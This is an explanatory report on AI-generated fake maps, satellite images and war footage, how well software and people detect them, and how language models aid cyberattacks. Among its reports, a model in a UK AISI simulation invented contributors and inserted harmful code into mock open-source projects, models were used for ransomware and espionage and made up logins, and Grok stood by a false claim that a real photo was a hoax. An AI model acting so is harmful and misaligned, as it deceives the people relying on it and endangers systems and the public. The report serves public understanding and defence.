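A GIS stores a border as a list of coordinates and attaches the country's name to the shape they enclose. An image model draws both the border and the name as pixels, with no coordinates to fix their positions, so either can end up in the wrong place.

An early study by Kang, Zhang and Roth (2023), *The Ethics of AI-Generated Maps*, used DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image model, to make 4,675 maps of continents, countries and American states from short descriptions. One map of Michigan had an extra region to the east, and one of Japan had invented territory to the west. Labels were strings of letters that resembled place names, and the roads of New York state were tangled. Four requests for the same map of Wisconsin gave four different outlines.

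Kang and colleagues also trained a detector on these maps and on 8,200 human-made ones from a Google search. It classified 90.8% of the test maps correctly, catching 616 of 702 generated maps and wrongly flagging 92 of 1,227 human-made ones. The test was easy because all the generated maps came from one model, which produced only square images. The software squeezed every map into a square before classifying it, so the detector may partly have learnt to recognise the distortion this caused in human-made maps.

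Image models have since become better at spelling, and their maps look much more professional. Sobczak and Gołębiowska (2026), in *Information Distortion and Cartographic Quality in AI-Generated Thematic Maps*, scored 704 maps from eight popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. Titles, style and layout scored highest, while the data shown on the map, place names and borders scored lowest. This is a problem because readers judge a map at a glance by its layout but rely on its borders. In interviews for *Generative AI in Map-Making* (Affolter, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 73% of participants raised ethical or practical concerns about relying on AI-generated maps, and some warned that a misplaced border could set off a political dispute.

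At an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro in July 2026, the US State Department displayed a map of Africa on which every labelled country was mislabelled. Nigeria was landlocked in the Sahara and Mozambique was in the Horn of Africa, according to Reuters' *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026). Reuters found a watermark in the image, detectable by software, showing that it came from OpenAI's tools. The department blamed a team member who had changed the slides in a hurry. A commenter on Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) compared the shapes with an atlas and suggested that they were river basins rather than countries. The shape labelled Uganda, for example, surrounds Lake Victoria.

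Nobody seems to have meant to deceive, and the audience noticed at once. A forger would be more likely to fool people by changing a single detail on an accurate map, and newer models make that easier. OpenBible.info's *Revisiting Bible “Vibe Cartography”* describes giving an old map of the Holy Land to two image models. GPT-4o added rivers that don't exist, while Google's later Nano Banana Pro changed the look of the map without moving its features.

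In September 2026 someone altered a French map of 1688 so that Lake Ontario became "Lac America". Donald Trump had ordered the lake renamed Lake America a few weeks earlier, and a post on a pro-Trump forum presented the map as proof that the name was older than the United States. The coastline gave no hint of forgery, but Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the University of Toronto's scan of the original reads "Lac Ontario ou de Saint Louis" and that the altered copy carried an OpenAI watermark. Without the scan or the watermark, a reader would have needed to know a good deal about seventeenth-century maps to spot the forgery.

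### The Lancaster bridge

A model can also generate a street-level scene from a place name, but the result only loosely matches the real place. In *GeoFidelity-Bench*, Tan (2026) compared street scenes generated by six models with real photographs of 112 street blocks in 25 cities. Giving the models the street and neighbourhood names brought the scenes closer to the real blocks, but adding exact coordinates helped only a little. Altering a photograph of a particular landmark is a more reliable way to fake it, as it is with satellite images.

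On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in northern England. A picture then appeared on social media that seemed to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learnt of the picture at 00:30 and stopped all trains over the bridge, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025). Engineers inspected the bridge and found it intact. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reported that the closure lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

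Headlines overstated the evidence that AI made the picture. GDN Online reported that a BBC journalist ran it through an AI chatbot, which flagged spots that someone might have manipulated. Chatbots are unreliable at this task. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the image's origin remained unverified and that nobody had opened a formal investigation. The transport minister Lord Hendy nevertheless called it AI-generated in a written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). The picture was certainly false, because the bridge was undamaged.

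Hendy wrote that Network Rail treated the image like any other unconfirmed report, which was surely right, because a needless inspection causes some delays, while a train on a broken bridge could kill people. A hoaxer can therefore cause delays with a picture that nobody has confirmed, as long as the damage it shows is possible, and the earthquake had just made this damage possible. Better detectors would help only if they were reliable enough for an engineer to leave a bridge open based on their results.

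### How a photograph becomes a video

A video is a series of still pictures, or frames, often 24 or more per second. Many video generators are diffusion models that work much like the image models described earlier, except that the network removes the noise from all the frames of a short clip together. The training loss is the same, but averaged over the whole clip. If the network cleaned each frame separately, a chimney could jump sideways from one frame to the next. Training on whole clips discourages this, because the network can estimate the noise better by comparing frames. When heavy noise hides the chimney in frame 10, for example, frames 9 and 11 still contain clues to its position. To animate a photograph, the software gives it to the network as a condition, usually as the first frame, and the network generates frames that could plausibly follow. The user can also describe in a sentence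 what should happen.

A five-second fake video of an explosion has 120 frames at 24 frames per second. If the first is a real photograph of the place, the model generates the other 119. The place looks right because it comes from the photograph. The model can also make the explosion look right because it was trained on footage of explosions, although it doesn't calculate how a particular wall in the photograph would break.

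On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds dissidents and journalists. Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of the entrance gates blowing apart in what looked like a precise strike. The clip was online within an hour of the attack, and the BBC and Sky News shared it. Alimardani and Gregory (2025) concluded in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that it was probably AI-generated. Both work at WITNESS, a human rights group whose expert team analyses suspected deepfakes. The clip contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. The bombing was real, but it was far less precise than the video suggested. It killed residents, commuters and visiting relatives, according to human rights groups, and killed and seriously injured prisoners.

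Other clips from that war contained errors typical of a model that fails to keep its frames consistent. A video of supposed damage in Iran showed firefighters who stood motionless and then vanished, and a distorted teddy bear that was too clean for its surroundings, according to EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*. *The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, describes lorries without drivers and protest signs in gibberish that resembled Hebrew. These errors come from 2025 models, and newer clips may not contain them.

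Tracing a clip to its first appearance is a more durable method. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted an aerial view of Tel Aviv in ruins under the words "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced it to a TikTok account that regularly makes fantasy scenes of destruction with AI. The clip became war propaganda after someone reposted it on a new account with a news caption.

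Most misleading video is real footage with a false description. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers more than 86,000 video posts on X that users had marked as misleading in attached notes. About 76% were of this kind, 13% were AI-generated and 9% were edited in other ways. Among images, the AI-generated share was 16%. These figures leave out fakes that nobody noticed. The AI-generated share rose over time, and AI-generated images were 56% more common among the most popular posts than in the collection as a whole. Reusing old footage still takes less effort than making a fake. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a commentator presented a 2015 fire in the Emirati city of Sharjah as an Iranian strike on a CIA headquarters in Dubai.

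### Why a set of fakes is harder to doubt

A picture of a crater doesn't show where it is, a news report names the town but offers no proof, and a map shows only that the town exists. When someone publishes all three together, each supplies something the others lack. Readers who compare them find that they agree and feel they have checked the story, even though all three came from the same source.

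The rule for combining independent pieces of evidence shows why this feeling misleads:

odds after = odds before × strength of item 1 × strength of item 2 × strength of item 3

Here the strength of an item, such as a news report or video, is how many times more likely it is to appear if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose a reader thinks the odds of an attack are 1 to 10, or about 9%, and gives each item a strength of 4. Three independent items raise the odds to 64 to 10, or about 86%. But if one person made all three from the same false claim, the second and third add almost nothing, because a forger who makes one can easily make the others. The odds should then be about 4 to 10, or 29%. Generative models make readers more likely to mistake such items for independent evidence, because one person can now make a matching set that used to take a team of people or several real witnesses.

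The same rule explains why fakes are more believable after real events. The earthquake in Lancaster made a damaged bridge more likely before anyone saw a picture, and the bombing of Evin prison really happened.

A single image can combine several of these cues. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "synthetic credibility" for generated images that borrow the look of trusted documents, such as news pages, official notices, receipts and charts. These images can also imitate signs of handling, such as a scanner's shadow, the glare on a photographed screen or the blur of repeated uploading. Viewers tend to take these as signs that the image was really scanned, photographed or shared. In one example, an AI model judged a fake notice about a postponed exam to be real, citing its consistent typography, layout and paper texture. Blur also helps forgers by hiding small errors.

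### What detection software catches

Yang and colleagues made 600 such images with GPT Image 2, an OpenAI model, and tested detection software on them and on 450 real images. The best commercial detector, from the company Hive, caught 75% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 1% of the real images. Two other commercial services caught about half of the fakes while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the real images. With the same limit on false alarms, three free detectors each caught fewer than 5% of the fakes.

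General-purpose AI models varied even more. The fifteen that Yang and colleagues tested caught 31% of the fakes on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, caught about 70% and wrongly flagged 4% of the real images. A small Llama model from Meta caught 86% but also flagged 80% of the real images, so it barely distinguished fake from real. The general-purpose models did worst on fakes that imitated photographs of a screen, catching 18% of them. Stronger models and image generators have come out since.

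Detectors of AI-generated images have been performing worse on the pictures people post online. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. The systems classified between 58% and 70% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. The share of real images that the systems wrongly flagged stayed roughly the same, so the decline came from missing newer fakes. Leading open-source detectors also struggled with an earlier collection of fakes from 2024, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). Their F1 scores, which combine the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 0.41 to 0.77 out of a maximum of 1.

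Even the most accurate of the six systems, GPT-5-mini, would be hard to use for screening. It caught 55% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15% of the real images. Suppose 160 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, about the share that Chrysidis and colleagues found among misleading images, and the rest are real. The system would flag 88 of the fakes and 126 of the real pictures, so most of its warnings would be false.

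These figures are a weaker guide to how well tools detect fake video, because the tests used still images. Software has more to examine in a video, such as movement and whether the sound matches the picture, but social media sites compress videos heavily. Alimardani and Gregory write that most detection tools work poorly on low-quality social media files. They add that a result such as "73 percent" means little to a user who doesn't know whether the tool can recognise the technique used to make the fake.

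Detection tools disagreed about whether a video from Borhan Street in Tehran was fake, and experts never settled the question. Iranian state media circulated the video on 15 June 2025, and it appeared to show a bombed six-storey building, wrecked cars and burst water pipes. A strike did hit the street and kill people. Some of the advanced tools that WITNESS's team used found signs of generative AI, and its experts pointed to physical inconsistencies. BBC Verify and Hany Farid, a professor who specialises in digital forensics, found no conclusive signs of fakery. The file was a recording of a screen playing security camera footage, so it had no original metadata and the image had passed through a second camera.

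Text gives software even less to work with, because a sentence has no camera noise or lighting. Detectors look for statistical patterns, such as a run of words to which a language model assigns unusually high probability. Schlippe and colleagues, reviewing this research, note that statistical methods quickly became outdated as language models improved and that results vary between languages. Text written jointly by a person and a model is especially hard to classify. So is a false report built on a true article, since many of its sentences may come from a human reporter. A two-line alert is also hard to classify because it is too short to show these patterns.

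## What fake imagery has done to public belief

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on Saturday, 28 February 2026, and Iran and its allies struck American bases around the Gulf the same day. That weekend, the altered Google Earth view of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain, described earlier, began to spread. Its history is unusually well documented because fact-checkers found the original picture and could soon compare the fake with real images of the damage.

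### The radar in Qatar

On the first day of the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had "completely destroyed" an American radar in Qatar. The radar, an AN/FPS-132, watches for ballistic missiles up to 5,000 kilometres away. It is American-made but technically Qatari, as The Aviationist (2026) points out, because Qatar bought it in a deal worth $1.1 billion. The Tehran Times, which had posted "Doomsday in Tel Aviv", repeated the announcement on X without a picture, according to Thompson's (2026) fact-check for Lead Stories, *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar*.

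The newspaper then posted two satellite images labelled as an American radar in Qatar before and after a drone strike. The post drew more than 950,000 views. Other accounts shared the picture in several languages, and its views totalled millions, according to an AFP report carried by the Taipei Times.

The picture may have started out with a different caption. Schenk (2026), also of Lead Stories, describes what appears to be the same pair in *Inconsistencies In Before/After Image Showing Damage To US Base In Bahrain*. That pair was on Facebook by 28 February, when it was said to show Bahrain. According to the news agency UNB, BBC Verify saw the Tehran Times version begin to circulate a day later. If the two pairs are the same, whoever changed the location to Qatar supplied a picture for the Guards' announcement, which had none.

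The parked cars were strong evidence that the image was fake. The "before" image dated from 10 February 2025, so if both photographs were real, drivers would have had to park in the same spots more than a year apart, in the middle of a war. Some buildings had also changed shape, according to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026), and Summers noticed extra ones at the top and bottom of the frame. Google's detection tool then found the company's SynthID watermark, which meant that Google's AI had generated at least part of the picture. Summers published these findings on 3 March, when BBC Verify and the fact-checkers at Misbar had already debunked the claim. Exposing the fake took about three days.

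The matching cars prove that someone built the "after" image from an old one, and the watermark identifies the maker of the software. Neither clue can establish whether Iran hit the base, but other images show that it did. Beaule (2026) reported in *What satellite images reveal about damage to US bases in the Gulf* that images from the supplier Planet, taken on 1 March, show that the strikes destroyed several large buildings and two satellite communications terminals at the headquarters. Genuine images that Reuters published show damage to the same white dome that appears in the fake. A before-and-after pair in The New York Times also shows damaged buildings, but the details differ from those in the forgery.

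The Guards had probably hit the radar in Qatar too. Sam Lair, a researcher at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, identified debris from its northeastern face and water left by firefighters in a satellite image from 3 March, according to Beaule, Charalambous and Inal (2026) in *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*. The radar's three faces together cover every direction, so damage to one would leave a gap without necessarily disabling the whole installation. In April, Al Jazeera published photographs from the ground of burnt components and wiring. The Aviationist cautioned that nobody could tell from them whether the radar still worked or how long repairs would take.

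In the first days, fact-checkers could not have told readers that the radar had been hit. On 3 March, Thompson exposed another fake of the same radar, which showed one octagonal antenna where the real building has three round ones. She searched for confirmation of the strike and found only articles repeating the Guards' announcement. The fake was wrong about the place and the damage, but the claim it illustrated was partly true, which makes it harder to say what false belief it left behind. Someone who trusted it would have believed that Iran had destroyed the radar, when Iran had damaged it to an unknown extent.

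People kept using fake satellite images after others had been exposed. On 13 November 2026 Iran said it had destroyed an American radar in Bahrain, which the United States denied, according to The Algemeiner's *US Denies Iran’s Claim That It Attacked Early-Warning Radar in Bahrain* (2026). An AI-altered satellite image then circulated as proof. It had been online since June, after earlier Iranian attacks that had damaged an American site, according to a brief report, Cedar News' *Un radar américain détruit par l'Iran?* (2026).

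Fake satellite images also followed the four-day war between India and Pakistan in 2025. AFP and DW both mention them, but neither reports how many there were or who saw them, so the two wars are hard to compare. Brady Africk, the analyst who told DW that the problem was getting worse, had experience with this kind of work. The conflict with Iran was eight months old by the end of October, so forgers had many more real strikes to illustrate and more chances to reuse old pictures.

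### How well people spot fakes

The largest test of people's ability to recognise AI-generated images comes from Microsoft. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed an online game in which players had to tell real images from AI-generated ones in a random mix. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% right, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. They did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes.

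Pavão (2025) set a harder test in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. He generated portraits with Midjourney, an image generator, from the captions of real photographs, and kept only the most convincing results. In 233 sessions of 20 pictures, 165 people averaged 54% correct. Accuracy ranged from 26% on the most deceptive picture to 87% on the easiest. People who looked longer did better, but on average they needed more than ten seconds to do meaningfully better than chance. Pavão notes that people scrolling through social media spend a fraction of a second on a picture and usually have no reason to suspect it. His sample was small and came mostly from his own contacts, who probably knew more about AI than most people.

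*Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026), from the University of Florida, reports that thousands of people shown real and fake faces did no better than chance on photographs but were right about two-thirds of the time on videos of people talking. Software was up to 97% accurate on the photographs but no better than chance on the videos. Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, thinks video gives people more to notice, such as timing and facial movement. People with stronger analytical and internet skills did better on the videos, and people in a good mood did worse.

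Overconfidence adds to the problem. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic evidence in court, reviews earlier research in which social media users overestimated their ability to recognise AI-generated material. It also cites a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance on images, sound and text, and tended to mistake AI-generated items for human work.

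No published study appears to have measured how well people recognise fake satellite images. Research on such images has concentrated on software. *Deepfake Geography* (2025), for example, trained and tested detectors on about 134,000 real and generated satellite images but did not test human viewers. The Microsoft result suggests that people would score below 62%, because players in that game struggled with landscapes and a satellite image has no faces or hands to inspect. But both experiments showed pictures one at a time without context. A satellite image usually comes with a place name, and the one in the radar case also came with a "before" image, so anyone could compare the two. In such a case the public needs the habit of comparing images, which nobody has tested either.

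The errors that people make on genuine pictures matter as much as their errors on fakes. Pavão's participants called 52% of the generated portraits AI, but they also called 44% of the real ones AI. The rule for combining evidence, from the section on fake news reports, shows how little such a verdict is worth:

strength of the verdict "this is AI" = share of fakes called AI / share of real pictures called AI = 0.52 / 0.44 ≈ 1.2

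Suppose one picture in ten is fake. When one viewer calls a picture fake, the odds that it is fake rise from 1:9 to 1.2:9, which raises the chance from 10% to about 12%. If Microsoft's players were equally good at judging real and fake pictures, the same verdict from one of them would multiply the odds by 0.62 / 0.38, or about 1.6, and raise the chance to about 15%. Someone who declares a war photograph AI-generated therefore gives other people almost no reason to think so.

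### The graves in Minab

On the first day of the war, American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a port city in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Later verification confirmed the photograph was genuine, as Alimardani and Rigot recount.

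Satellite imagery gave better evidence about the strike itself. A Planet image from 4 March shows at least eight impact sites in a Revolutionary Guards naval compound, and the school is among the damaged buildings, according to Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026). The image shows that the attack happened, which makes the graves much less surprising, but it can't show whether a particular photograph of graves is authentic.

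The liar's dividend, the advantage of dismissing real evidence as fake, comes largely from how easy the accusation is to make. Before generative models, someone who wanted to reject a photograph had to allege something others could check, such as a wrong date or a staged scene. Saying "It's AI" requires no such detail. As van Ess said of Google's tool, it is enough that everyone knows the technology exists. Whoever has the evidence must then answer the accusation. Alimardani and Rigot write that the victims in Minab had to prove that their deaths and grief were real.

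The word "liar" fits some cases better than others. The opposition accounts may have sincerely believed what they wrote, since the Iranian state has a long record of deception and has dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication. A sincere denial still brings the same advantage, and learning that it was an honest mistake does not help a bereaved family.

Fakes that support the victims' account make denial easier. The Iranian embassy in Austria published an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag from the Minab attack, and Google's detector showed that Google's AI had made it, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. As with the damaged base in Bahrain, the image was fake but the attack was real. Anyone who wanted to doubt the graves could now point to a proven fake on the same subject. The forger apparently meant to strengthen a true story but probably weakened it.

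AI chatbots can also wrongly dismiss real images. When the Spanish broadcaster RTVE used a genuine photograph of the wrecked school, users of X asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it was real. Grok wrongly answered that the picture was old, and people claimed that it came from a 2021 attack in Kabul. Grok stood by the error for hours and called the news reports a hoax. The photograph was falsely called recycled rather than AI-generated, but the chatbot's answer made the claim seem fact-checked.

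Well-known tips for spotting fakes have led to false accusations. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Alimardani and Rigot explain that such lettering is common on mass-produced textiles in places where English serves as decoration. Garbled text is better evidence of fakery in map labels, where genuine coordinates would be correct. Gibberish coordinates helped expose a generated satellite image that supposedly showed American and Israeli jets bombing a painted outline of an aircraft in Iran.

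Governments have more to gain than anonymous accounts do from dismissing footage as fake. In March 2026 President Trump accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon" and, without giving evidence, accused Western media of coordinating closely with Tehran, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. *Satellites show extent of Iranian precision strikes* (Aris, 2026) reports that Trump called all footage of Iranian strikes, burning ships and downed aircraft AI-generated. The Decoder's milder account is safer to rely on. Some of what Trump described did exist. After Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, AI-generated pictures of the ship on fire flooded social media, although the United States said the attack had failed. But it would have been false to call all the footage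 fake, because by early May a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), had found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites in the region.

### Documented harm and feared harm

Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists thinks that false satellite images could easily cause mass panic and confusion and quickly sway public opinion. He also fears that they will devalue the genuine analysis that lets outsiders challenge what governments say. But he does not expect such images on their own to start wars or influence targeting. That seems right for countries with their own satellites, whose officers have better images than those on X. In the AFP report, Africk describes a less direct route, in which fakes affect public opinion about entering a war or move financial markets.

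None of the reports on the radar image describes a panic, market movement or military decision that followed from it, or shows a change in opinion. A view count records how often a post appeared on a screen, and some viewers were surely sceptics or people who came to mock it. To measure the effect on belief, researchers would have to show the fake to one group and genuine images of the base to another, then ask both how badly Iran had damaged the base. The difference might be small because the base was in fact damaged.

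Effects on the news trade are better documented. Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its coverage of Iran that were very likely AI-generated. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the broadcaster WDR and Stern were also affected. The Decoder reports that an Iranian photographer admitted feeding unlabelled images from a Revolutionary Guards platform into this supply chain. Most newspaper readers cannot check a picture the editors have accepted, so a fake that passes through an agency does more damage than the same fake on an anonymous account.

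Forgers have also impersonated companies that analyse satellite images. An account on X posed as MizarVision, a firm in Shanghai, and posted a false satellite image of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery with the firm's logo. The smoke plumes were copies of one another, all at nearly the same stage of an explosion. The real company publishes only on two Chinese platforms and had said in February that any X account in its name was fake. Tal Hagin, who studies information warfare, told AFP that open-source investigators had used public satellite images to get around censorship in countries such as Iran, and that disinformation agents were now exploiting that method.

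People who consider the danger overstated can point to how quickly fakes are exposed. The radar image was exposed in about three days. When pictures appeared to show the civilian terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire during a militant attack, the satellite company Vantor used its own images to help show that they were fakes. Satellite evidence has the advantage that another camera can photograph the same place. But quick checks depend on access to images, and during the Iran war the main suppliers delayed or withheld images of the region. The known cases also include only fakes that somebody exposed, so they can't show how many were never caught.

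Old footage also misleads people, without any use of AI. During the first days of the war, users passed off a video of the February 2025 funeral of Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah as the funeral of Iran's supreme leader. They also presented a picture of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in fog, more than ten years old, as the tower on fire. A video of the 2015 warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, was reused as a scene from Iran, according to the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Writing about the June 2025 war, PolitiFact said that misrepresented material had historically been more prominent than AI imagery in breaking news. The counts of misleading posts in the previous section are consistent with this.

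Old footage can show only what a camera once recorded. Nobody had an old satellite image of the Fifth Fleet headquarters in ruins, so a forger who wanted one had to make it. The New York Times found more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder, including some of explosions in streets that nobody had attacked. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said on 4 March that the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated material in a conflict. AI fakes have added to the reuse of old footage without replacing it, and the share of posts that each kind makes up is weak evidence of which kind people remember.

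Lasting doubt is the hardest harm to assess. Alimardani and Rigot describe a population that didn't know what to believe during the June 2025 attacks. Some Iranians thought the state was inventing civilian deaths until they saw the consequences themselves. Decades of official lies had already made people distrustful, and false alerts during the war added to the doubt. The effects of these two causes can't be separated after the event, and no survey has tracked trust in satellite images over time.

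Professionals, at least, have so far kept their trust in satellite images. Ynetnews' *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) reports that the Associated Press based an October 2026 investigation on such images and checked it with four regional officials. The investigation found that more than 115 drone and missile strikes had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites through August. In the first two days of the war, Iran had destroyed the protective covers around radar equipment at the base in Bahrain that the fake image had presented as being in Qatar.

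## Attack code written by language models, and the mapping systems it can reach

A satellite image passes through a ground station, the supplier's catalogue, and often a map server and a GIS before an analyst opens it. Someone who breaks into any of these systems can steal, change or delete the data without forging a convincing image. Language models make such break-ins easier because they can write code and, when used as agents, run it, read the result and try again. Attackers have used them to write malicious programs and deceptive messages, look for software flaws and carry out intrusions.

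### Malicious programs and phishing messages

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* how a criminal had used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminal sold it on online crime forums for $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have built working versions alone. Anthropic could read the conversations, so it was well placed to report what the model wrote, but it knew much less about what the buyers did with the ransomware.

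The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured a related ability in simulation. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra invented contributors and slipped harmful code into mock open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read and offer changes to). The test involved no real systems, and the 29.2% rate in AISI's simulations doesn't predict how often the model would do this elsewhere.

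Phishing messages trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test messages to 101 volunteers. Of those who received messages researched and written by a language model, 54% clicked, the same share as for messages by human experts. In a control group that received ordinary junk mail, 12% clicked. The groups were small and the models are now two years old, but the result fits the headline experiments described earlier, in which readers found AI-written and human-written claims about equally believable.

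An intruder who wants to tamper with maps would probably try to steal a password. An administrator's login to a map server gives the intruder the same powers as the administrator, and a detector for fake images would not detect the intrusion.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Breaking in through a software flaw takes discovery, or finding the flaw, and exploitation, or using it to make the program do something its owner doesn't want. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, assessed these two abilities separately in Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws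 in every major operating system and web browser.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index for exploitation and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap slightly, so the gap between the two models is less certain than the jump above the trend. Some sceptics who saw no gap had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Glasswing's members received.

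The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

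Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting software flaws, while its advantage in finding them was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which were serious. Exploitation is the greater worry for people who run map servers, because after a flaw is published, attackers know about it while some owners still haven't installed the fix. A model that can turn a description of the flaw into a working attack makes that period more dangerous.

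Later models have improved further. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems in tests run with OpenAI, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Intrusions run by agents

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, treated AI-assisted hacking as largely hypothetical in its 2025 edition. The blogger foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that by 2026 the report listed real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by states using AI. Anthropic published the best-known case in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping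 in at a few decision points. The model also made things up, including logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

AISI built a simulated network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a small company's weakly defended systems. It estimated that this would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

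A simple calculation shows why long attacks were out of reach for so long. If a model has the same chance p of completing each step and gets only one try, then:

chance of finishing = p^32

The chance of success is about 27% at p = 0.96 and about 72% at p = 0.99. Agents can retry a failed step, so real figures don't follow this formula exactly, but a small gain in reliability at each step can still make occasional success routine.

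AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network than The Last Ones, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that security experts recommend and, unlike The Last Ones, had no weak path planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the outcome, and Constantin adds times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

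| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models cost $10 to $11 an hour, but the newer one costs less per run because it finishes sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

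The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking requests, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions against concluding that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. The missing security team is less unrealistic than it sounds, though, because in the best-documented attack on a mapping server, nobody noticed the alert that the security software raised.

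### Map servers on the open internet

GeoServer is free software that publishes map data online. It often has to accept requests from anyone because the public uses the maps. A critical flaw in it, CVE-2024-36401, became public on 30 June 2024. The flaw let outsiders run programs on the server without logging in. Eleven days later, intruders used it to enter the network of a large US federal agency. They got into a second GeoServer on 24 July, and also moved from the first to a web server and a database server. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, investigated and published the lessons in 2025.

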